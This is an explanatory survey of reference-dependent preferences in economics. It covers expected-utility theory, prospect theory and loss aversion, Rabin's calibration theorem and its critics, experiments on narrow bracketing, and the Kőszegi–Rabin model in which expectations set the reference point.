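# Reference-Dependent Preferences and the Critique of Stable Expected-Utility Maximisation

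## Stable preferences, expected utility and the idea of a reference point

Reference-dependent preferences are preferences in which a person values an outcome partly by comparing it with a benchmark, such as what she already has, what she was aiming for or what she expected to get. Models of these preferences date mostly from 1979 onward and amend expected-utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. In the standard account, a person has fixed wants that concern only where she ends up, and she picks whatever serves them best on average. Critics, among them the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and the economist Matthew Rabin, have gathered evidence that people also react to gains and losses as such, and that rewording a choice can be enough to change what people pick. Economists still disagree about how widely this evidence applies. This matters in practice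 because anyone who predicts what a person will do, or infers what she wants from her past choices, relies on some version of the standard account.

### How expected utility works

Expected utility theory began with a puzzle about a coin game, retold in *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018). Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one ducat to the average payout (half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), so the average is infinite. Yet nobody would expect Paul to demand an infinite price for his place in the game. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people weigh the utility of money, meaning how much it is worth to them, and that each extra ducat is worth less to a person who already has many.

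Suppose a woman has $10,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth, so her current utility is 100. Someone offers her a coin flip in which she gains $4,400 on heads and loses $3,600 on tails, for an average gain of $400. Heads would leave her with $14,400, which has a utility of 120, and tails would leave her with $6,400, which has a utility of 80. The expected utility of the bet is the average of the two, 100, which is the same as her utility if she declines, so she is indifferent. If the prize were any smaller, she would refuse. Her caution comes entirely from the shape of the square-root curve, which is concave. In expected-utility theory, having a concave utility curve is the same thing as being averse to risk.

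If the bet is a hundred times smaller, with a gain of $44 or a loss of $36, her utility curve is almost straight over that range and she accepts. She would risk losing $36 for any prize above $36.07. In general, a person who maximises expected utility is close to neutral about small risks. Rabin later based his best-known argument on this point, proving that under expected utility, ordinary caution about small bets would imply absurd caution about large ones.

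Written out, the value of a gamble L to someone with prior wealth w is

U(L) = p₁u(w + x₁) + p₂u(w + x₂) + … + pₙu(w + xₙ),

where each x is a possible gain or loss, each p its probability, and u the person's utility function. The outcomes need not be money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses an umbrella: the person who takes it is dry and encumbered whatever the weather, while the person who leaves it at home ends up either wet or both free and dry. How good each of those results is, and how likely rain is, settle which act is better.

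### What the formula takes for granted

Three separate assumptions sit inside that line of algebra, and evidence against one of them need not touch the others.

The w inside the brackets reflects the assumption that outcomes are final states. The woman in the example evaluates $14,400 and $6,400, not a gain and a loss. Economists call this integration, because she adds the bet to everything else she has. O'Donoghue and Sprenger give two reasons for integration: it lets one utility function cover insurance, investment and gambling, and it allows people to become less cautious as they grow richer. It is less appealing as psychology. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) pointed out that integration turns a $20 bet on a coin into a choice between current wealth W and an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20, and hardly anyone thinks about $20 that way.

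The expected-utility formula multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, so raising the chance of a prize from 1% to 2% adds as much value as raising it from 50% to 51%. This linearity follows from the independence axiom. Under the axiom, a person who prefers gamble L to gamble L′ must also prefer a given chance of L to the same chance of L′, if both come with the same third gamble otherwise. People violate the axiom in well-known ways. Barberis (2012), in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics*, reports that people would rather have a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $5,000 than a sure $5, yet would also give up $5 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing $5,000, as if they gave that probability a weight greater than 0.001. Much of the literature studies this weighting of probabilities separately from reference points.

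The remaining assumption is that one stable ranking lies behind all of a person's choices and does not shift with the description of the options, the other options on offer or her recent history. This is separate from the assumption that people care only about final states. Someone could care a great deal about losses and do so consistently for years, while someone else could care only about final wealth yet rank the same two final states differently on Monday and Tuesday.

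Economists draw preferences as indifference maps, charts whose curves join combinations of goods that a person likes equally well. Kahneman, in *A Psychological Perspective on Economics*, recalls that these maps puzzled him for a long time because he kept looking for a mark showing the person's current position. The maps have no such mark because current position is supposed to be irrelevant.

### Why economists hold on to stable preferences

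*Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey by Jacobs (2016), collects the reasons economists have offered for assuming that preferences are stable. Milton Friedman saw the assumption as a division of labour, in which psychologists study where wants come from and economists study what follows from them. Robert Michael and Gary Becker worried that explanations would be empty without it. If an economist may say "her tastes changed" whenever a prediction fails, no observation can count against the model.

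Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, took the assumption of stable preferences furthest. They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and compared them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. An economist who sees behaviour change should therefore keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden ones. Their main example was that people who hear a lot of good music come to want more of it. To explain this without a change in taste, they supposed that people value musical appreciation, which a listener produces from her time and accumulated skill. Past listening builds that skill, so an hour now yields more appreciation. The effective price of appreciation therefore falls, and she consumes more of it. With heroin, past use lowers the euphoria from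 a given dose, so the effective price of euphoria rises. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly responds to price, she takes more heroin while enjoying less euphoria. A testable implication is that taxes will do little to cut addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods.

Stigler and Becker's paper is a serious piece of work, and its charge that appeals to unstable tastes have been a "convenient crutch" still has force. But they offered stable tastes as a research strategy and conceded that no direct proof was possible. They also left out attitudes to risk, which they called one of the richest sources of ad hoc assumptions about tastes, and Kahneman and Tversky built their case on those attitudes.

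Jacobs observes that the arbitrariness complaint also applies to the stable-preference view. When behaviour changes, a theorist can look for a factor that changed at the same time, or suppose an unobservable one if she finds none, then add it to the utility function and declare the function stable. Whether preferences are stable then becomes partly a matter of definition.

Economists also need to assume that preferences are stable in order to measure them. They cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from choices, a method called revealed preference. If someone takes an apple when she could have had a pear, they infer that she prefers the apple. To combine several such choices into a ranking, they must assume that she understood her options, that the setting of each choice did not affect it, and that her preferences did not change between choices. Inconsistent choices might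 therefore reflect unstable preferences or irrationality, and the data alone cannot distinguish the two. Studies of household consumption over time have rarely found such inconsistencies, but incomes in those data mostly rose, which leaves few chances for them to appear. Laboratory experiments without that problem have found many.

Another argument is that inconsistent preferences lose people money. A person who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A. She ends up with what she started with and less money. Theorists call this a money pump. Jacobs gives the usual reply that a person who notices the pattern can stop trading. In one experiment, subjects who had lost money this way began to choose consistently, which suggests that inconsistency can persist where nobody exploits it.

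Kahneman's own explanation for the survival of the standard assumptions is the least grand of all: they keep the mathematics manageable.

### Two problems with the same ending

In their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups of respondents one hypothetical problem each. The sums were in Israeli pounds, and a typical Israeli family then took home about 3,000 a month. One group of 70 people imagined that they had just received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then chose between an even chance of winning 1,000 more and a certain gain of 500. The other group, 68 people, imagined having just received 2,000, then chose between an even chance of losing 1,000 and a certain loss of 500.

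| | Starting gift of 1,000 | Starting gift of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | gain 500 (chosen by 84%) | lose 500 (chosen by 31%) |
| Risky option | even chance to gain 1,000 (16%) | even chance to lose 1,000 (69%) |
| Final position, safe | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Final position, risky | 1,000 or 2,000, equally likely | 1,000 or 2,000, equally likely |

Anyone who judges options by their final states faces the same decision in both columns, so they should take the safe option twice if they are cautious and gamble twice if they are bold. Yet the share choosing the gamble rose from 16% to 69%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this 53-point gap means that at least about half of people would have answered differently had they received the other version. The imaginary stakes are a fair objection, but it is hard to see why they would produce this particular reversal.

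Kahneman and Tversky concluded that their respondents had ignored the starting gift and judged only what came after it. They replaced the utility of wealth with a value function v(x), where x is a gain or loss from a reference point, in this case the position just after the gift. Sensory perception is also reference-dependent. Rabin (2002), in *A Perspective on Psychology and Economics*, notes that 50 °F in summer can feel colder than 45 °F in winter, even in the same clothes.

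The reversal also constrains the curve's shape. A sure gain of 500 must be worth more than half as much as a gain of 1,000, and a sure loss of 500 must hurt more than half as much as a loss of 1,000. Kahneman and Tversky called this diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each additional unit matters less the further it lies from the reference point. It makes people cautious about gains and willing to take risks to avoid losses. Barberis adds that this has a limit, since a person who stands to lose much of what she owns will be very sensitive to any further loss.

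Loss aversion, the third feature of the value function, needs other evidence, because neither problem mixes gains with losses. Kahneman and Tversky inferred it from the fact that most people turn down bets such as an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. The value function must therefore be steeper for losses than for gains, and the ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on gains is now written λ.

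A simple example separates the effect of the value function's curvature from that of loss aversion, λ. Suppose a gain of x is worth √x and a loss of x is worth −2√x, so that λ is 2. In the first problem the certain 500 is worth 22.4 and the gamble 15.8, so the person plays safe. In the second the certain loss is worth −44.7 and the gamble −31.6, so she gambles. Setting λ to 1 would halve both of these negative values and leave her choice unchanged. For the bet on $100 against $110, though, her choice depends on λ. With λ at 2 the bet is worth about −4.8 and she declines it, whereas with λ at 1 it is worth about +0.2 and she accepts. Experiments with actual gambles are needed to establish how large λ is and for what share of people it exceeds 1.

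Kahneman imagines two investors opening their monthly reports. One's wealth has fallen from 4 million to 3 million, and the other's has risen from 1 million to 1.1 million. The first has more reason to be satisfied with her finances, but the second is presumably happier today. Bernoulli's theory covers only who has more reason to be satisfied. Kahneman grants that its answer is sensible and mature, but he thinks a theory of how people actually choose cannot leave out their feelings.

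### A milder critique and a stronger one

How the 1979 problems affect the standard account depends on which of three kinds of psychological finding they are. *Psychology and Economics* (Rabin, 1998) separates findings that describe people's preferences more realistically, findings about errors in how people form beliefs, and findings that make it misleading to think of people as maximising stable and coherent preferences at all. In the 1997 working paper that preceded this survey, Rabin ranked the three groups by how much damage they do. More realistic descriptions of preferences stay within the rational-choice framework. Biased beliefs are a more radical challenge, though a person who holds them is still trying to get what she wants. The remaining findings amount to "an even more radical critique", since they put in doubt whether she has settled wants.

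Leaving beliefs aside, there are two critiques of the stable utility function. The milder one is that economists wrote down the wrong function. In his 2002 essay, Rabin described the correction as replacing U(c) with U(c, r), where c is what the person ends up with and r is her reference level. He considered this among the least radical changes anyone could make to economics. The person still maximises, and economists can still use revealed preference to learn what she cares about, as long as they keep track of r. Absolute levels still matter too. Rabin and Barberis both stress that few people in the field think anyone cares only about gains and losses.

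The stronger critique is that for some choices no stable utility function exists. Rabin's examples include people who mispredict how much their own tastes will change, and decisions so sensitive to framing, or to the set of options on offer, that it is hard to trace them to any preference independent of the frame. If so, an observer who infers preferences from choices may be recording how the question was posed. Rabin admitted that his sorting of the critiques was somewhat "Procrustean", and the 1979 problems fit both categories. On the milder reading, the two groups had different reference points, 1,000 and 2,000 above their old wealth, and one stable function U(c, r) accounts for both answers. On the stronger reading, the groups faced the same choice, since no money changed hands and the final positions matched. Only the wording moved the majority from one option to the other. Kahneman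 allows that some departures from expected utility are somewhat reasonable, but holds that nobody can defend changing a choice because of the wording.

Which reading is better depends on what sets the reference point, and Barberis remarks that Kahneman and Tversky offered relatively little guidance on this. The reference point might be current holdings, a recent gift, a goal or an expectation. A theorist who may pick whichever level fits the data after the fact has the same freedom that Michael and Becker objected to in explanations based on changing tastes, and Stigler and Becker could fairly call r a new crutch. For the milder critique to hold up, researchers need a rule that fixes r before they see the choice, and a function U(c, r) that then predicts what people do. Botond Kőszegi and Rabin have proposed such a rule, in which the reference point is what the person recently expected. Where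 choices keep shifting with the wording or the menu even after researchers have fixed r, the milder critique is not enough and the stronger one applies.

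## Rabin's calibration theorem on small and large bets

Expected-utility theory implies that people are nearly neutral about small risks, yet most people turn down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. The theory can explain this caution only by a concave utility curve, and Rabin's 2000 paper, *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proves that this explanation fails. A curve that bends enough to explain refusing the small bet would also make the person refuse large bets that no sensible person would turn down. The proof assumes no particular formula for utility, only that the curve is concave and that the person would still refuse the small bet if she were somewhat richer or poorer.

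### The proof

Take a woman with wealth w who refuses the bet. In the notation of the previous section, her refusal means that

½u(w + 11) + ½u(w − 10) ≤ u(w),

which rearranges to

u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10).

The next eleven dollars are worth no more to her than the last ten. If the last ten give her one unit of utility, the next eleven give her at most one unit in total.

If she becomes $11 richer, her last ten dollars are the top ten of the eleven she gained. Because utility is concave, those ten are worth no more per dollar than the eleven as a whole, so they are worth at most 10/11 of a unit. If she would also refuse the bet at this wealth, the next eleven dollars are worth at most 10/11 of a unit too. If she would still refuse it after gaining those, the limit for the following eleven is (10/11)², and so on.

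The loss of an eleventh at each step compounds, so by the time she is $1,100 richer, the limit has fallen to 0.000073 of a unit. *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem* (Wakker, 2005) uses a looser bound that is quicker to derive, in which a dollar loses an eleventh of its utility for every $21 of extra wealth, and reaches the same 0.000073 at $2,100. On either bound, a modest windfall would leave her almost indifferent to money.

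Everything she could ever win is therefore worth at most

1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

Each successive $20 loss lowers her utility by more than the one before. By concavity, the ten dollars just below her last ten are worth at least a unit, so losing $20 lowers her utility by at least 2 units. She would also refuse the bet at wealth w − 20, so the ten dollars below that point are worth at least as much as the eleven above it. By concavity, those eleven are worth at least as much per dollar as her last ten, or at least 1.1 units. The next $20 loss therefore lowers her utility by at least 2.2 units, and repeating the argument gives at least 2.42, 2.66 and 2.93 for the three after that. Losing $100 lowers her utility by at least 12.2 units. No prize is worth more than 11 units, so she will not risk $100 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

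### How large the absurdity is

The argument still holds if every sum is multiplied by ten. Someone who always refuses to risk $100 for $110 must refuse to risk $1,000 for any amount of money.

One objection is that nobody refuses such a bet at every level of wealth, and that a millionaire might accept it. Rabin also worked out the case of a person who has $290,000 and refuses the bet only while her wealth is below $300,000. The table gives his figures for the largest prize she must refuse, on an even chance, in each case.

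| Possible loss | Refuses $100/$110 at every wealth | Refuses it only below $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $550 | $550 |
| $600 | $990 | $990 |
| $800 | $2,090 | $2,090 |
| $1,000 | any sum | $718,190 |
| $2,000 | any sum | about $12 million |
| $10,000 | any sum | $1.3 billion |
| $20,000 | any sum | $160 billion |

Limiting the assumption to wealth below $300,000 weakens the result less than one would expect. The range from $290,000 to $300,000 contains about 91 steps of $110, after which an extra dollar is worth at most about 1/5,800 of what it was worth at the start. However willing she is to take risks above $300,000, the value of an extra dollar cannot rise again, because her utility function is concave.

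Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, shortened the range further. If a person refuses the $100/$110 bet at every wealth level in a range of only $20,000, then at the bottom of that range she will refuse an even chance of losing $3,450 or winning $10 million. She will also decline to pay four cents for a one-in-100,000 chance of $10 million, a ticket worth $100 on average. If she instead turns down $100 against $105, the loss that makes her refuse the $10 million bet rises to about $90,000. If she turns down only $100 against $101, it rises to $3.7 million, and refusing that bet is not absurd. So the theorem draws absurd predictions from the ordinary amount of caution that people report about ordinary bets, but not from very slight caution.

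### Samuelson's colleague

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a lunch companion an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The companion refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets.

A hundred such bets are a very good offer, with an expected gain of $5,000. If the colleague wins k of them, he finishes with 200k − 100(100 − k) = 300k − 10,000 dollars, so he loses money only if he wins 33 or fewer. By the binomial formula, the chance of that is 0.00044, or about one in 2,300. He loses more than $1,000 only if he wins 29 or fewer, and the chance of that is one in 62,000.

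Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser cannot give both of the colleague's answers if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. After 99 bets, he would refuse the hundredth whatever had happened so far, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 bets to 99, and so on back to no bets at all.

Samuelson's colleague refused a coin toss that would lose him $100 or win him $200, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson thought his mistake was accepting the hundred, whereas Rabin's argument suggests that the problem is refusing the single bet. Suppose the colleague is a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. Then his next $200 are worth no more to him than his last $100, and each further $200 is worth at most half as much as the $200 before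 it. If his last $100 is worth one unit of utility, any gain, however large, is worth less than two units, while losing $200 would lower his utility by at least two. The theory therefore predicts that he would refuse to risk $200 on a coin toss for a billion dollars, and there is no reason to think he would.

Loss aversion fits what he said much better. If gains count at face value and losses at λ times face value, the single bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × λ × 100, or 100 − 50λ. That is negative when λ exceeds 2, a threshold close to many estimates, though the size of λ is disputed. With λ at 2.25, the single bet is worth −$12.50 to him. Two tosses taken together give him a one-in-four chance of gaining $400, an even chance of gaining $100 and a one-in-four chance of losing $200. He values that combination at +$37.50, so he refuses one toss and accepts two. He values a hundred tosses at $4,999.80,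 because losses are so rare that loss aversion takes off only about 20 cents.

This is also a problem for loss aversion. If one more toss is enough to make him accept, the risks he already carries from his job, house and pension should be enough too. Ellis and Freeman (2020) argue in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* that nobody can avoid all other risks, so a person who considered all his risks together would show no noticeable loss aversion over moderate stakes. The larger risks would determine whether he gained or lost overall, and the $100 would make little difference. To refuse the single bet, he must be loss averse and must also judge the bet by itself, which economists call narrow bracketing.

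The point holds well beyond loss aversion. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) considers a person offered an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $12, who already faces an unrelated risk with a standard deviation of $3,525. Uncertainty about a job or the price of a house could easily be that large. For a suitable risk of this size, accepting the bet never lowers her chance of ending up above any given sum, and for some sums raises it. This is called first-order stochastic dominance, so anyone who prefers more money to less should accept. Adding the small bet to a wide spread of outcomes moves the whole spread up by a dollar and barely widens it. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) concludes that no theory of choice under risk, including prospect theory, can describe people who refuse small favourable bets, respect dominance and take account of their other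 risks all at once. Experiments suggest that people don't take account of their other risks.

### Evidence that people judge bets one at a time

Tversky and Kahneman devised the standard demonstration in 1981, and Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated it with real money. Subjects saw two decisions on one sheet and knew that both would count towards their pay:

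- A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25% chance of gaining £10
- C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75% chance of losing £10

Prospect theory applied to each decision separately leads to A and D, the safe option for the gain and the gamble for the loss. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50. Each outcome is ten pence better with B and C, so no attitude to risk can justify choosing A and D. A dislike of complicated options can't justify it either, because the two pairs are about equally complex, as *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) notes.

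In a London laboratory, 28% of the 53 subjects who played for real money chose A and D, and only 11% chose B and C. When Rabin and Weizsäcker offered another 45 subjects the four combined gambles, nobody chose A and D. The share choosing A and D rose to 54% when the stakes were hypothetical and a hundred times larger. In a survey of the American public, also with hypothetical stakes, 66% chose A and D, but only 6% did when the survey presented the combinations.

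Another problem in Rabin and Weizsäcker's survey asked respondents to make two choices together: one between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and one between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. About half picked the dominated pair, and 29% still picked it when they saw the combined gambles. Narrow bracketing cannot explain the 29%, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit they have no good explanation. Their estimate that 89% of people bracket narrowly also relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same attitude to risk.

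They also prove, more generally, that any narrow bracketer will choose a dominated combination in some pair of simple, unrelated decisions, unless adding the same amount of money to all of a gamble's outcomes never changes her caution about it. This exception is hard to use in defence of expected utility, because a cautious person of this kind who refuses a small bet at one level of wealth refuses it at every level, so Rabin's theorem applies to her.

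Choosing A and D shows that a person does not bracket broadly, but not that she brackets narrowly, since she might partly consider the other decision or be confused. Ellis and Freeman designed experiments that could detect people who bracket neither narrowly nor broadly. Subjects divided budgets, sometimes in several parts that added up to one payoff, in an investment task, a task of sharing money with others, and a shopping task with made-up goods whose values the experimenters set. Between 40% and 43% of subjects behaved consistently with narrow bracketing, at most 15% with broad bracketing, and roughly half with neither. When Ellis and Freeman assigned each subject to the model that best predicted their choices, adjusting for how much each model rules out, they classified 73% as narrow, 14% as broad and 5% as in between. They suspect that narrow bracketing is a shortcut rather than a considered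 taste. Consistent with this, subjects in London made far fewer dominated choices when the payoffs were already combined for them.

### What the critics dispute

Critics of Rabin's theorem dispute what counts as expected utility and whether people really refuse small bets at many levels of wealth, but nobody has found an error in its mathematics.

Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, argue that Rabin refuted only the model in which utility depends on final wealth, although he claimed to have refuted expected-utility theory. The theory's axioms require people to weigh utilities by probabilities, but they allow utility to depend on income, meaning the amount won or lost. Cox and Sadiraj offer a utility-of-income function that follows a square-root curve within $100 of zero and straight lines beyond. A person with this function refuses to risk $100 for $110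 at any level of wealth, but sensibly risks $1,000 once the prize reaches about $1,700.

The example works by measuring outcomes from the person's current position. Wakker replies that utility of income is reference dependence under another name, and that Rabin himself had proposed it as loss aversion. In his own, simpler example, a person values gains at face value and losses at λ times face value. With any λ above 1.1, she refuses to risk losing $10 to gain $11 at every wealth level, with no absurd implications at large stakes. Much of the dispute is over what counts as "expected utility", since both sides agree that utility of final wealth cannot produce the refusals. Cox and Sadiraj also concede that utility of income has a weakness, because it implies that a person puts the same amount into risky assets however rich she becomes. Their remedy is a function of both initial wealth and income,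 which closely resembles the U(c, r) of the previous section with current wealth as r.

Other economists tried to keep final wealth and drop the rule that people weight utilities by their plain probabilities. Safra and Segal found that this often fails because, with some restrictions on how caution changes with wealth, Rabin's result carries over to several well-known alternatives to expected utility, though not to all. In some theories people underweight a 50% chance of winning, and Wakker notes that common estimates put its weight at about 0.42. In an even bet to win $11 or lose $10, the gain is then worth $4.62 (0.42 × $11) and the loss $5.80 (0.58 × $10), so the person refuses even with no reference point and no curvature in utility. This explanation competes with loss aversion, and only an experiment can separate the two.

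Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006) question Rabin's premise in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*. They point out that refusing a bet over a range of wealth implies a minimum level of risk aversion, and that the minimum Rabin needs is far above what economists measure. The common measure is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which describes attitudes to bets sized as a share of wealth. To refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 with wealth of $290,000, an expected-utility maximiser would need a coefficient above 250. With a coefficient of 1, she would refuse only if her wealth were below $1,100.

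Bombardini and Trebbi (2012), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, estimated a coefficient of about 1 from a game show with payoffs above half a million dollars. Contestants were nearly neutral about small stakes and cautious about large ones, as expected utility requires. This is good evidence that a single curve can describe people playing for life-changing sums. It is weaker evidence about why people refuse small bets, because a contestant who could still win a fortune has every reason to treat a small prize as part of something larger. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano's argument has a similar problem. They are right that a reasonable expected-utility maximiser would accept the bet at $290,000, but Rabin claimed that people refuse it. Buyers of home insurance are similarly cautious over moderate sums.

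So it matters how one person's choices change as her wealth varies. In *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier evidence compared different people with different wealth, which does not show how any one person's choices would change. They gave 590 American students 28 choices each between a sure sum and a slightly better gamble around it, and varied the sure sum from $15 to $135. In a typical pair of choices, a student chose between $15 for certain and an even chance of $7 or $25, and then between $135 for certain and an even chance of $127 or $145. The estimated chance of choosing the sure sum fell from 68% at the lowest sum to 33% at the highest. Harrison and colleagues conclude that, for students at least, Rabin's premise is false and the paradox does not arise.

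The finding is a serious problem for anyone who assumed the premise was too obvious to test, but it gives final-wealth expected utility only limited support. These students had different amounts of money outside the laboratory, and an extra $120 can hardly have changed their circumstances. If they had been adding the experimental sums to everything they owned, their caution should not have vanished within $120. They seem instead to have judged the numbers on the screen, where a swing of $8 looks large next to $15 and trivial next to $135. The screen also presented none of these outcomes as a loss, so the students never faced the choice Rabin had in mind, in which a person with a given level of wealth risks part of it.

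An earlier experiment by Cox, Sadiraj, Vogt and Dasgupta pointed the other way. Most of 41 German students preferred a sure sum to an even chance of €100 less or €110 more, at sums from €3,000 to €110,000. The experimenters could offer such amounts only because the students had a small chance, decided at a casino, of receiving them. Harrison and colleagues reasonably object that wealth on those terms is close to hypothetical.

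### A test of which departure causes the refusals

A team at Erasmus University Rotterdam tried to separate the rival explanations by measuring each one in the same people. They first measured the utility of moderate sums for 77 students and found it close to a straight line. When offered an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11, 88% of the students still refused, so the curvature of utility could not explain their refusals.

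To test probability weighting, the team had measured the chance of winning that each student treated as 50%, which averaged 63%. They then offered each student the same stakes at that student's own figure, so that someone at the average faced a 63% chance of gaining €11 and a 37% chance of losing €10. If underweighting the chance of winning fully explained the earlier refusals, the students should have accepted, but 74% refused. This correction assumed that people weight the chances of gains and losses by the same rule. When the team allowed different rules for gains and losses, the average figure fell to 52%, which left almost no correction, and 87% refused. The team's estimate of λ for the same students was about 2.

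They also tested the reference point directly. In one version, students received some money and then chose whether to risk losing €10 for a chance of gaining €11. In the other, the same final sums appeared as gains, with a choice between a certain €10 and a gamble on €21 or nothing. In the first version 78% refused the gamble, compared with 62% in the second. Anyone who cared only about final sums would have answered both alike, so the difference is evidence against every theory that leaves out the reference point, including those with probability weighting.

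The data support a somewhat weaker claim than the team's conclusion that loss aversion is the only cause of the refusals. The direct comparison showed a change of 16 points out of 78, and most students still played safe when no loss was in view, though with so few subjects that majority could be chance. The team's case rests mainly on ruling out other causes in a small group, mostly finance students, whose losses came out of a €10 fee they had just received. It also assumes that the students measured gains and losses from the money they already had. They had no idea beforehand which bets they would face, but someone who had spent the week expecting to gamble might have used a different starting point.

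## The Kőszegi–Rabin model, in which expectations set the reference point

Prospect theory has no rule for deciding whether a student who has just received €10 measures her losses from that €10 or from what she hoped to take home. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) propose that the reference point is what the person recently expected to happen, and that her expectations are correct, even about her own behaviour. An economist who knows the person's ordinary tastes and the situation she faces can then calculate r before seeing what she chooses, as the milder critique requires.

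### Two kinds of utility

The person's utility from an outcome c, when her reference point is r, is

u(c|r) = m(c) + n(c|r).

Consumption utility, m(c), is the utility of textbook economics and depends only on what a person ends up with. Gain–loss utility, n(c|r), depends on how c compares with the reference point r. Kahneman and Tversky's value function covered only gains and losses, but the Kőszegi–Rabin model adds the two utilities, so it counts both the benefit of having money and the pleasure of having more than expected.

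She makes the comparison separately for each good. With shoes as good 1 and money as good 2,

n(c|r) = μ(m₁(c₁) − m₁(r₁)) + μ(m₂(c₂) − m₂(r₂)).

If a shopper expected to keep her money and go without shoes, then when she buys a pair she feels the shoes as a gain and the money as a separate loss. If she netted one against the other, loss aversion would have no effect on an ordinary purchase.

The function μ turns a difference in consumption utility into a feeling of gain or loss, and it is the same for every good. Kőszegi and Rabin motivate this with a coin toss for a paper clip and a coin toss for $10. People would risk the paper clip more readily. Both stakes are too small for the curvature of m to matter, so the difference has to come from gain–loss utility, and it does if losing something of little value hurts little. They admit that the link is surely not as tight as they make it. In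 the simplest version, which most applications use, μ consists of two straight lines:

μ(x) = ηx for a gain, and μ(x) = ηλx for a loss.

Here η is the weight on gain–loss utility relative to consumption utility, and λ is loss aversion.

The λ in this formula is larger than the one an observer would infer from choices. Suppose η = 1 and λ = 3. Losing a dollar lowers the person's utility by 4, of which 1 is consumption utility and 3 is gain–loss utility. Gaining a dollar raises it by 1 + 1 = 2. An observer would therefore infer that she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, which is close to many estimates. In general, the inferred ratio is (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η).

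Expectations are often uncertain, so the reference point can itself be a probability distribution. If she expects the distribution G and faces the distribution F, her utility is

U(F|G) = ∬ u(c|r) dG(r) dF(c),

the average of u(c|r) over every outcome she might get, paired with every outcome she might have expected. Suppose she expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50. Half of the comparison is a gain of $50 and half is a loss of $50. With η = 1 and λ = 3 her utility is 50 + ½ × 50 − ½ × 150 = 0, so the disappointment cancels the whole benefit of the money. Earlier theories of disappointment, by David Bell and by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, instead had her compare the $50 with the average she expected, which is also $50, and feel nothing. O'Donoghue and Sprenger show that this changes behaviour. If a person's expectations become riskier while their average stays the same,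 she chooses as before under the older theories but becomes more willing to take risks under Kőszegi and Rabin's.

The formula weights outcomes by their actual probabilities. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that people do not do this, and that their model therefore mispredicts some behaviour, such as buying insurance against unlikely losses.

### Why expectations and not the status quo

Most economists had taken the reference point to be the status quo. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that the evidence for this assumption could not distinguish the status quo from expectations, because laboratory subjects plausibly expect to keep whatever they have. Outside the laboratory the two often differ. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will feel a loss, even though she has gained relative to her current wealth. A person who misses a concert is disappointed if she had planned to attend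 but not otherwise, although in neither case does she lose anything she owned. Learning that a painful dental procedure is unnecessary can feel like a gain, but it is hard to identify a status quo from which to measure that gain.

Economists had already been using expectations implicitly, choosing a reference point to fit each case. To explain why people refuse small bets, they measured losses from current wealth. To explain why workers resent wage cuts, they measured losses from the expected salary, although a worker on reduced pay still adds to her wealth every month. Setting the reference point at what people expect covers both cases, and trade as well. A shopkeeper who expects to sell her shoes does not count giving them up as a loss, and a customer who has budgeted for shoes does not count the price as one. The endowment effect should therefore fade among people who expect to trade.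 Kőszegi and Rabin use this to explain why experienced sports-card collectors showed little of it in a field experiment.

This is persuasive, but most of it consists of examples that Kőszegi and Rabin chose. They acknowledge that research on what sets the reference point is limited, and they call it extreme to assume that expectations alone determine it.

The reference point is set by the expectations a person held between first focusing on the decision and shortly before the outcome. The lag is necessary because someone who learns five minutes in advance that a long-expected $100 is not coming will change her beliefs at once, but will still feel five minutes later that she has lost $100.

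### Plans that a person will carry out

In this model, a person's choice depends on her reference point, which depends on her expectations, including what she expects to choose. Kőszegi and Rabin deal with this circularity by allowing only expectations that she would fulfil.

Suppose she knows that she will choose from a set of options D. Option F is a personal equilibrium if

U(F|F) ≥ U(F′|F) for every other option F′ in D.

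F is a personal equilibrium if, when she expects F, she prefers no other option in D. Often more than one option meets this condition. She can make any plan that she will stick to, so Kőszegi and Rabin assume she makes the best one. A preferred personal equilibrium is the personal equilibrium with the highest U(F|F), the utility of expecting F and then getting it.

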